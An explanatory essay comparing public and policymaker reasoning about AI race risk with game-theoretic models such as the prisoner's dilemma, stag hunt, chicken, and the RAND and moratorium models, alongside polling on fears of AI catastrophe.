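# How laypeople and policymakers reason about AI risk and competition compared with expert models

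## The question and the concepts it needs

An AI race is a contest between companies or states to build more capable AI first. Much of the argument about such races concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some researchers think building it could be catastrophic for everyone, including the winner.

Many people who first hear that claim ask why anyone is still building it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for the claim in its starkest form in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect their readers to ask this. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book, sets out the usual reply, which is that no company or engineer can end the race by quitting. Google would carry on if OpenAI shut down, and OpenAI would carry on if one worried engineer resigned, so she would only have given up her salary. An AI researcher similarly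 told Canadian legislators, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the heads of the AI companies are scared of what they are close to building and would like the race defused, but generally do not believe this is possible.

Someone who asks the question weighs one decision against its likely result. The reply adds a second party, whose actions affect which decision is right. Game theory formally studies decisions that depend on each other in this way, and game theorists describe an AI race by a few quantities: how likely catastrophe is, what winning and losing are worth, what each side expects the other to do, and which threats each side believes. It takes empirical research to find out what laypeople and policymakers use instead of these quantities.

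The reply may also not describe anyone's real motives. Yudkowsky and Soares think it explains only part of what happens at the AI companies. They give more weight to familiarity with extreme risk, optimism about untested ideas, and executives who have never fully absorbed what they say in public. They also recall that when OpenAI began, people did not give the now common answer that China will build it first.

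### Three games

In game theory, a game consists of players, the options open to each, and payoffs. A player is anyone whose choice affects the outcome, such as a government, a company or a single engineer. A payoff is a number representing how good an outcome is for one player. It can reflect money, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* also mentions being the winner and feeling guilt. A choice is dominant if it is best for a player whatever the others do. The Encyclopedia of Information Systems' *Game Theory* defines an equilibrium as a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only its own.

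Three small games recur in writing about conflict between states. The tables below use the rankings in W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory*, a supplement to a textbook on international politics. They replace its "cooperate" and "defect" with restraint and racing. Each player ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

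| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing is dominant here. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had held back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that a player needs to know only its own payoffs to choose.

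**Stag hunt**

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a rabbit alone. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma in that each player prefers mutual restraint to racing while the other holds back. Mutual restraint is therefore everyone's first choice, and it is an equilibrium. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because nobody wants to be the only one holding back. Each player does best by matching the other, so it must know or guess whether the other will show restraint.

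**Chicken**

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the story behind this game, two drivers speed toward each other, and the first to swerve loses face. Each wants the other to swerve, and the worst outcome is the crash that happens if neither does. There are again two equilibria, and in each, one driver swerves while the other drives on. A player must know or guess whether the other will swerve, and then do the opposite.

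Confidence that the rival will hold back is a reason for restraint in the stag hunt and a reason to race in chicken, but it makes no difference to the choice in the prisoner's dilemma. To see why the first two games differ, let *b* be the probability a player assigns to the rival's restraint, and suppose the ranks measure actual value. In the stag hunt, restraint is worth 4*b* + 1(1 − *b*) and racing 3*b* + 2(1 − *b*), so restraint is better when *b* is above one half. In chicken, restraint is worth 3*b* + 2(1 − *b*) and racing 4*b* + 1(1 − *b*), so racing is better when *b* is above one half. A survey that measures only whether Americans trust China therefore cannot show whether that trust should lead them to favor restraint or racing.

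The threshold of one half depends on the payoffs chosen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a stag hunt in which a shared deer is worth 100, a hare 99 and nothing 1, and treats it as the same game as one with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0 because the outcomes are ranked in the same order. But if the numbers also measure how much better one outcome is than another, a hunter in the first game should go after the deer only if he is about 99 percent sure his partner will too. In the second game, anything over 50 percent is enough. So two people can agree that a race is a stag hunt, and agree on how likely the rival is to cooperate, but still disagree about what to do because they value the outcomes differently.

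W. W. Norton describes such games as more like metaphors than accurate pictures of international politics, and theorists disagree about which, if any, fits the AI race.

### The security dilemma and deterrence

States can end up in a race that none of them wanted. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of how this happens in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He defined the security dilemma as the fact that many of the means by which a state tries to make itself safer make other states less safe. Those states then respond in kind. Britain, for example, needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet was bound to menace any country with a coast, colonies or seaborne trade, whatever Britain intended. When Germany built a powerful navy before the First World War, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them. Jervis thinks they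 were right about that, but they often overlooked that German colonies and trade had been vulnerable to the British fleet all along.

The security dilemma helps explain where the payoffs and beliefs in a game come from. Jervis used both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma to study it, and he argued that the fear of being exploited drives it most strongly. A state is exploited when it holds back and its rival does not (the outcome worth 1 in the first two tables). A state that could survive this can wait to see what its rival does, but one that could not has reason to act at the first ambiguous sign.

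The American debate over the hydrogen bomb was about how bad it would be for the United States if the Soviets built one first, which is the number in a single cell of the tables. Opponents of a crash program thought the United States had enough margin to live with a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be catastrophic. Jervis adds that decision makers act on how vulnerable they feel, which can differ from how vulnerable they are.

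Deterrence means preventing an action by making a threat that the other side believes. A nuclear threat is hard to believe because carrying it out would also hurt the state that made it. W. W. Norton treats nuclear crises as games of chicken, in which the state willing to run the greater risk of war is likely to make the other back down.

In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten built a well-known puzzle on this difficulty, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A chain store faces a series of small firms, each of which decides whether to enter its market. The store can respond to a new entrant with a price war, but that costs it more than sharing the market would. When the last firm arrives, the store has no later firms to deter, so it will share. A price war against the second-to-last firm would therefore deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies back to the first firm, so the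 threat should never deter anyone. Selten accepted the logic but said that in the store's place he would fight the early entrants anyway, and would be very surprised if this failed to work. He had never met anyone who said they would follow the argument, and in his experience even mathematically trained people who saw that it was valid refused to act on it.

### Laypeople, policymakers and experts

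Research on how people judge risks distinguished laypeople, technical experts and decision-makers long before the current debate about AI, and Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) listed better communication among them as one of the field's aims. A layperson is someone with no professional training in AI, security policy or game theory, which in most studies means a member of a general-population survey panel. A policymaker is an elected or appointed official, or someone on the staff who advises one. This definition depends on office, so it can include legislators who know no more about AI or deterrence than their voters do. The heads of AI companies fit badly into these categories because they compete in the AI race, and some trained as researchers, but they hold no public office.

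"Expert" covers a more varied group than the other labels. AI researchers build or study the systems, and their opinions mostly concern what the systems will do. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and joined the company's board in September 2026. He expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if it is built "without more robust alignment". His forecast is about the technology and doesn't mention a rival. Forecasters put probabilities on many kinds of questions and wait for events to prove them right or wrong; they may know little about AI. Strategists study conflict and bargaining between states, and they usually start by considering the rival.

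AI researchers, forecasters and strategists hold different views, and only the strategists usually use game theory. A gap between the public and AI researchers is therefore poor evidence of a gap between the public and game theorists. An expert model is an explicit description of a race, usually in game-theoretic form, that states the players and their options, payoffs and beliefs. This makes it narrower than an expert's opinion. Strategists often write different models of the same race.

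### Three comparisons

Few studies compare the judgments of laypeople and officials with the results of a formal model for the same situation. Claims that the public misjudges the AI race tend to conflate three comparisons that need different evidence.

The simplest comparison is between lay and expert beliefs. A researcher asks a survey panel and a group of AI researchers how likely catastrophe is, then compares their answers. This requires no game-theoretic model, but the same number can mean different things to the two groups. Axios reports that inside an AI lab, a 10 percent chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. In ordinary life, almost nobody would accept those odds from a plane or a drug.

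Comparing lay choices with a model's predictions takes more work, because people have to make real choices under rules and payoffs the researcher sets. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tried something close to this at the RAND Corporation in early 1950, with professional colleagues instead of laypeople. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they persuaded two colleagues to play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. The Nash equilibrium required the players to defect every time, but they did not. John Nash replied that this did not show that defecting is irrational in a game played once, and he doubted that people could reason backwards through a hundred moves. Howard Raiffa ran informal experiments at about the same time and found that neither "tutored" nor "untutored" subjects behaved as the backward reasoning implied, so laypeople are not the only ones who depart from a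 model.

A model's recommendations are distinct from its predictions. Selten considered both in his chain store game. He thought the backward induction argument might be sound theory, but he rejected it both as a forecast and as advice. The stag hunt raises a different problem because it has two equilibria and gives no definite recommendation to a player who has no view about what the rival will do.

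A survey respondent might think catastrophe much more likely than most AI researchers do, expect China to hold back, and want the United States to hold back too. Although she disagrees with the researchers about catastrophe, her choice is the best one under the model if her payoffs are those of the stag hunt above. A strategist may think her naive about China, but that is a disagreement about the value of *b*, and her reasoning from that value is sound.

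For a similar reason, a departure from a model is not by itself an error. Someone who cooperates in a supposed prisoner's dilemma because she cares about the other side, or wants to keep a promise, has different payoffs from those in the model. On the view in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she is then not in a prisoner's dilemma. Critics object that if new payoffs can explain any surprising choice, no choice can count against the theory.

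That objection is strong. Researchers can address it by measuring what people value separately from what they choose, but experimenters seldom do this. The economist Jörgen Weibull complained in 2002 that they specify the rules of a game carefully and then assume the players' preferences. To show that a respondent has reasoned badly about a race, a researcher would need to know how the respondent ranks the outcomes and what they believe about the rival, and then show that their choice is inconsistent with them.

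Some faults in reasoning are easier to identify. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. Nicholson considered what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did, and concluded that building was better on balance. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would build, which Jervis thought strongly biased the analysis. By Nicholson's own account, if both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off than before, whereas if neither built, it would have been in the same position without spending the money.

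## How expert models describe an AI race

The payoff tables for the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken take each player's ranking of the outcomes as given. To say which game an AI race resembles, a theorist has to derive that ranking, usually from how dangerous superintelligence would be and how much a state would gain by building it first. Theorists who do this arrive at different games, mostly because they differ on a few assumptions. A very small model can show which assumptions matter.

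### A model with two states

Suppose two states each choose whether to build superintelligence or hold back. Let *p* be the probability that superintelligence, once built, causes a catastrophe, *W* the winner's gain if it does not, *L* the loser's loss, and *D* each state's loss in a catastrophe.

If neither state builds, nothing changes and both get 0. If one builds alone, it gains *W* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *D* with probability *p*, so on average it gets (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*. Its rival loses *L* or *D* with the same probabilities, for an average of −(1 − *p*)*L* − *pD*. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first superintelligence affects the outcome, so each gets ½(1 − *p*)(*W* − *L*) − *pD* on average.

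Now suppose that losing is exactly as bad as winning is good, so that *L* = *W*. The gains and losses from a race between two builders cancel, which leaves only the danger:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* |
| A builds | (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, −(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* | −*pD*, −*pD* |

If B builds, A should build too. A faces the same risk of catastrophe either way, and by building it avoids an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*W*. If B holds back, A compares (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* with 0, and building is better when (1 − *p*)*W* is larger than *pD*. That inequality rearranges to

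*p* < *W* / (*W* + *D*).

Below this threshold, the race is a prisoner's dilemma because each state builds regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer that neither built. Above it, the race is a stag hunt because each state wants to build only if the other does.

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good (*D* = 9*W*), the threshold is 10 percent, and the race is a stag hunt once *p* exceeds it. A reader who thinks victory would let one side shape the whole future might set *W* as high as *D*, which raises the threshold to 50 percent. For someone who thinks a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1 percent.

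In the stag hunt, A's choice also depends on *b*, the probability it assigns to B's restraint. By holding back, A gets 0 with probability *b* and −(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* otherwise. By building, it gets (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* with probability *b* and −*pD* otherwise. Holding back is at least as good when

*b* ≥ (1 − *p*)*W* / (*pD*).

With *D* = 9*W* and *p* = 0.2, A should hold back if it thinks B is at least 44 percent likely to do the same. At *p* = 0.5, the threshold falls to 11 percent. At *p* = 0.05, it rises to about 210 percent, so A should not hold back even if it is certain that B will. These figures are calculated from invented payoffs, and nobody has measured them.

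The loser's loss *L* affects how much trust restraint requires. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the required trust rises from the 44 percent above to about 62 percent. *L* does not change the threshold above which the race is a stag hunt, because it does not affect the choice of a state whose rival holds back. A politician who dreads a Chinese victory may therefore still be in a stag hunt, but has reason to want more assurance before agreeing to stop. Jervis put this fear of exploitation at the center of the security dilemma.

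### The dispute over which game it is

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. In their model, exactly one of the countries will develop AGI, and each chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk.

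The first country to develop AGI receives *A*. The other receives *B*, which is also positive because that country can adopt the technology later. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction and war between great powers. If both move at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*.

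A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) on average. If this gain exceeds *c*, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller than *c*, the race is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. For example, with *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.25, accelerating alone gains 20, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 10 and in a stag hunt if *c* is 30. When *c* is 30, a country should keep to the baseline if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too.

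The report's title describes only one of its two results. Abraham and colleagues put no figures on *A*, *B* or *c*, so the model cannot show which game the United States and China are in. They conclude that the two countries will keep accelerating as long as both judge the advantage of being first to be larger than the risk.

They also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each and the countries earn returns on ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint is easier when AGI is less likely to arrive soon. Suppose accelerating alone would still be worth 10 on balance if AGI arrived now. If each round has a 50 percent chance of producing AGI, two countries that commit to a pace in advance will keep to the baseline only if it earns each of them over 10 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 10 percent, about 1.1 more is enough. Two governments that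 agree about the dangers can therefore reach different decisions if one expects AGI within two years and the other expects it in twenty.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. The title alludes to proposals for an American crash program, such as the one modeled on the Manhattan Project that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended funding in 2024. For the sake of argument, Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind such proposals that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well-informed actors that care above all about their own survival.

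They then argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A state that saw its rival nearing such an advantage would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. (Under a later proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction, states would deter each other by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.) A state that avoided war would still have to control a hastily developed system stronger than any army. If it succeeded, the few people commanding the system could overpower their own country's institutions. Winning might therefore end the liberal democracy that a US project was supposed to protect.

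From this Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would prefer that nobody built, and that neither would build if it expected the other to hold back. The second claim needs more than the first, since players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual restraint and race anyway. What rules this out is the assumption that states seek only survival. In the two-state model it amounts to setting *W* at or near zero, which puts the threshold near zero as well, so that almost any danger produces a stag hunt. A government that wanted dominance for its own sake would still be tempted. (The payoff table printed in the paper does not help: read in the usual order, with the row player's payoff first, it makes restraint best whatever the rival does.)

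An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how much trust a state might need before it stops building superintelligence. The United States is about to build it and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, and it considers Chinese dominance exactly as bad as losing control. The United States therefore builds, and would stop only if it were at least 90 percent confident of Chinese restraint. Katzke and Futerman argue later in the paper that verification could be far from perfect and still allow cooperation, because the race is so much worse than restraint. That holds if the chance of catastrophe is high. If the chance is 10 percent and Chinese dominance is considered just as bad, verification would have to be very good.

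*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve each state's own interest. In its model, each state either races or pauses. The model assumes a 15 percent chance that a racing state causes a catastrophe if it wins, based on surveys of AI researchers, and no chance that a pausing state does. It varies four other quantities: the leader's head start, how much the winner gains at the loser's expense, how uncertain the technology is, and the cost of catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

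Depending on these, the states end up in one of four situations. In what the paper calls Preemption, both race. In Trust, both would pause if they could count on each other. In Safe Harmony, each pauses regardless. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it expects to win anyway, and the state behind it races to catch up.

Putting numbers into the paper's formulas gives thresholds for when states race or pause. With two evenly matched states, a winner that takes everything, and low technological uncertainty (0.1 on the paper's scale), both race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, they need mutual trust to pause. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. If one state has a lead large enough to win 88 percent of races run at equal pace, the leader pauses and the laggard races when the harm is between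 about 1.4 and 3.6 times the value of a safe win.

Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited now but growing, because people increasingly see loss of control as damaging. As evidence they cite open letters from experts, opinion polls, and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. The expert model and public opinion come closest here, but the link is weak. A respondent who tells a pollster that she worries about extinction has not said how much weight she gives it relative to winning, which is the ratio the formulas require. She also has no direct say over whether her government races.

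In all three papers, restraint can hold once catastrophe is bad enough, but the papers differ on the value of winning. Abraham and colleagues allow the prize to be arbitrarily large, while Katzke and Futerman assume that states want it only to keep someone else from getting it.

The models also differ on whether holding back alone achieves anything. It achieves nothing in the RAND model, because both countries incur *c* as soon as one of them accelerates. In the moratorium paper, a pausing state can still win, and if it does, no catastrophe follows. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as a win is good and the risk is 15 percent, evenly matched states in the moratorium paper pause without any trust in each other, under the conditions just described. With the same figures in the two-state model, where a lone pause doesn't reduce the danger, a state needs 63 percent confidence in its rival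 before it will pause.

"Restraint" means different policies in different models. Only Katzke and Futerman compare racing with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. The RAND baseline still leads to AGI, and in the moratorium paper's formulas, one state eventually wins even when both pause, though it does so safely. A person who favors slower development and a person who favors a ban could each cite these models, but they would be relying on different comparisons.

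### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *p* as a result of competition, whereas the two-state model treats it as a fixed property of the technology. Several teams race to build the first AI. Each has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI succeeds with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

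A team that cuts its precautions slightly becomes a little more likely to win and a little more likely to cause a disaster if it does. How far it cuts them depends on the maximum capability and on enmity. When the maximum capability is high, skill varies widely between teams, so skimping on safety seldom changes who wins. Enmity runs from 0, if a team does not care who succeeds, to 1, if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Greater enmity always raises the risk.

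The authors' most surprising result concerns what the teams know. With enmity at 1 and a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, two teams that know nothing about each other's capabilities or their own take full precautions, because the slightly better chance of winning isn't worth the added risk. A team that learns it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind cuts its own precautions to stay ahead. The race is always safest when neither team knows anything about capabilities. If teams do have some information, publishing everyone's capabilities can be safer than letting each team know only its own, provided enmity is low and skill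 counts for little.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many competitors.

Roussel and colleagues find that uncertainty about the technology has a related effect. Doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the boundaries for evenly matched states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, since neither state can be confident that a sprint would succeed. These findings do not necessarily contradict the case for verification, which also gives rivals information, because an inspector's confirmation that a rival has stopped is a reason to stop as well. But real inspections could easily also reveal what a spy might report, such as that the rival is three months behind, which is a reason to hurry.

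If haste makes AI more dangerous, as Armstrong and colleagues assume, the race can also become a game of chicken. Keep *D* = 9*W*, and suppose that *p* is 5 percent when one state builds alone and can take its time, but 20 percent when two states race. In units of *W*, a lone builder gets 0.5, its rival gets −1.4, and two racing states get −1.8 each. Each state now wants to build if the other holds back and to hold back if the other builds. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic in their model, where a second accelerating country adds no danger, but they list that assumption among those future work might change.

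*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate what to do. A simulated population of 100 teams plays races of many rounds. Some teams always follow safety procedures, some never do, and some start out safe and then copy their opponent's previous move. Unsafe teams save the cost of precautions and move faster, but they risk a setback that wipes out their gains. A monitor may also catch them in any given round, and they then earn nothing for that round.

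The results depend on how close the finish is. When it is near and the final prize is much larger than the income along the way, the outcome depends almost entirely on speed. Let *s* be the speed of an unsafe team relative to a safe one. A population of safe teams earns more than a population of unsafe ones if the risk of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/*s*. For safe behavior to spread by imitation, however, the risk must exceed 1 − 1/(3*s*). The 3 appears because teams of the same type split the prize equally, while an unsafe team takes all of it from a safe one, so an unsafe team's shares against the two types of opponent add up to three times a safe team's.

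If cutting corners makes a team 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33 and 78 percent. The range between them is a dilemma zone, where all the teams would do better by being safe but drift toward being unsafe. With five teams in each race, the upper limit rises to 94 percent, because a larger group is more likely to include one team that cuts corners and wins. Above the dilemma zone, teams choose safety without needing a rule. Below 33 percent, everybody gains from speed, and a rule against it would leave the teams worse off.

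When the finish is far away, safe strategies do well. In part of this range, teams stay cautious even though faster, riskier development would earn them more on average, and Han and colleagues would encourage risk-taking there. Their advice rests on a model in which a setback destroys the gains of the team that caused it or, in one version, those of its competitors as well, while people outside the race lose nothing. If the danger is to everyone alive, the developers' average earnings are a poor measure of what society should want.

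### Objections to the models

Most of these models treat a country as one person with one set of payoffs, but two nations could be in a stag hunt even if the people who decide for them are not. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that governments play domestic games at the same time. An American administration faces a presidential election every four years, so the ruling party may lose power within two years over a sacrifice that helps the country over twenty. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries steer their companies, which leaves out firms that race one another inside a single country. Katzke and Futerman see a danger in concentrated power, which could also separate a leader's interests from the country's, since a leader who expected to control the superintelligence could gain a great deal from a project that ruined the country's democracy.

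States may also disagree about the danger, although Abraham and colleagues assume they agree and Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of catastrophe as an objective fact. Suppose American officials put *p* at 20 percent and Chinese officials put it at 5 percent, with *D* = 9*W* for both. China then builds regardless of what the United States does. American officials who know this must set *b* at zero and build too, even though they would have kept an agreement. Convincing only one government that the risk is high would therefore not be enough to prevent a race.

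Restraint also has drawbacks that the two-state model leaves out by setting its payoff to 0. Holding back could delay cures and economic growth, and an elderly leader who expects superintelligence to extend human life might care about the delay personally. If mutual restraint lowers each side's payoff by half of *W*, the threshold for a stag hunt rises from 10 to 15 percent. The loser's payoff matters too. Under the RAND assumption that the second country also benefits from AGI, a race can be better for both sides than mutual restraint when the danger is small. Even if the loser only breaks even (*L* = 0), this is true in the two-state model when *p* is below about 5 percent. There is then no dilemma, as in the low-risk zone that Han and colleagues describe.

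The loser of the race might also keep building. The two-state model counts only the first superintelligence, on the theory that it could prevent or defeat a later one. If the loser finishes its own system and that system can also cause a catastrophe, building in response to a rival adds to the danger. If the two systems fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 36 percent at *p* = 0.2. With *D* = 9*W*, each state then does best to hold back whatever its rival does once *p* passes 11 percent, and the race is a stag hunt only when *p* is between 10 and 11 percent. Whether a race is a stag hunt can therefore depend on whether one well-behaved superintelligence would protect the world from the next, a technical question that few surveys ask.

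The practical difficulty with an agreement is getting the parties to comply. Verification can be enough in a stag hunt, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires penalties. Penalties depend on detecting violations, as Abraham and colleagues point out for their repeated game.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about detecting a superintelligence project. They draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections open enough to prove compliance may also expose military secrets. This trade-off makes ordinary AI hard to control, since its civilian and military uses look alike and it will be everywhere. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need enormous data centers that satellites can see. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training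 across many sites or use much less computing power.

### What the models ask of people

The games in these papers had no human players, so evidence of what people believe about each quantity has to come from other research.

| Quantity | Effect on restraint when it is higher | What to ask about people |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe (*p*) | Favors it | How likely do they think catastrophe is? |
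| Loss in a catastrophe relative to the winner's gain (*D*/*W*) | Favors it | How do they weigh the danger against the prize? |
| Loser's loss (*L*) | Raises the trust it requires | How much do they fear a rival's victory? |
| Probability that the rival holds back (*b*) | Favors it in a stag hunt, discourages it in chicken, makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma | What do they expect the rival to do? |
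| Speed gained by cutting safety | Discourages it | Do they think winning and caution conflict? |
| Knowledge that a rival is close | Usually discourages it | How do they act when they learn the race is tight? |
| Belief that rivals will punish or sabotage a project | Favors it | Which threats do they believe, and which would they carry out? |

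## How likely people think catastrophe is

Pollsters almost never ask people to estimate *p*, the probability that superintelligence, once built, causes a catastrophe. They ask whether AI is moving too fast, or how worried people are that it will end the human race. Inferring *p* from the answers takes some work, and often they imply very little about it.

### What the public tells pollsters

Two 2026 polls found that nearly two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too fast. In September, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found that 64 percent think AI is developing "too fast," 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February, and the chart in its *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing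 too quickly* (2026) shows 63 percent for "too quickly," 19 percent for "about the right pace," 2 percent for "too slowly" and 16 percent not sure. Almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of its three answers, but the share that finds AI too fast was barely higher than in Pew's poll, so that share probably does not include many people who had no opinion and had to choose something.

The poll results are less consistent on party differences. In a poll of May 29 to June 1, 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC later found that about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought so. Republicans may have followed President Trump, who opposes slowing down, or the two pollsters may have sampled different people and worded their questions differently.

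None of this measures *p*, because a truck driver who fears for his job and a researcher who fears extinction can both answer "too fast." So can someone who merely didn't expect AI to advance so quickly. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. Questions about AI's overall effect have the same weakness. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 42 percent of 1,330 adults expect AI to affect the United States negatively over the next decade and 17 percent positively, but "negative" could mean anything from worse schools to human extinction.

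In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about the possibility "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth." Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned, though at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported that the combined share had fallen to 36 percent in a late 2024 sample of 1,110, and YouGov (2025) reported that concern had risen again since March of that year. So concern has not risen steadily as AI has improved. In the 2024 poll, concern was higher among respondents who said they knew a great deal about AI, at 49 percent.

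Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a more recent poll, in which The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. Only about 2 percent did both, since a quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not rank AI as a top issue. Most of the voters who did rank it as a top issue are therefore probably worried about something other than extinction.

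It is unclear why some people expect the end of humanity but rank other issues higher. They may feel that voting cannot affect the outcome. They may also have chosen "likely" without meaning much by it, in which case the 27 percent figure overstates how many people hold the belief in a way that would affect their decisions.

### The public beside the experts

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, surveyed about 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI will do within ten years, and each participant rated a random 15 of them on a six-point scale from "will not happen" to "will happen." The researchers converted the ratings to scores from −100 to +100.

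| In ten years, AI … | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 | +18.1 |
| is more intelligent than humans | −5.9 | +17.6 |
| destroys many jobs | +56.5 | +45.7 |
| is misused by criminals | +90.5 | +67.7 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | +79.0 | +47.0 |
| improves our health | +69.3 | +19.7 |

Across all 71 statements, the experts averaged +25.2 and the public +12.7, so laypeople generally expect less from AI. They expect it to do less for health, teaching and living standards than experts do, and they even rate criminal misuse as less likely. But they give higher ratings than experts to statements about AI surpassing people, escaping human control or destroying humanity.

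The scores are positions on a six-point scale, not probabilities. A score of −20 corresponds to the third point, so the public's average answer on the destruction of humanity is just on the "will not happen" side of the middle. The expert averages are also based on few people. If 119 experts each rate 15 of 71 statements, about 25 of them rate any given one. The gap on destroying humanity is wide enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance in which experts rated the statement, but the gap on jobs could be.

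Another possible explanation for the gap is that laypeople avoid the ends of the scale. Their average scores run from −46 to +69, while the experts' run from −76 to +91. People who answer cautiously will seem to overrate whatever experts consider least likely, which among the 71 statements was the destruction of humanity. Caution cannot fully explain the gap, however, because the public readily rejected other statements. On average, the German laypeople surveyed gave −46 to the idea that AI will help us have better relationships, rating it less likely than AI destroying humanity.

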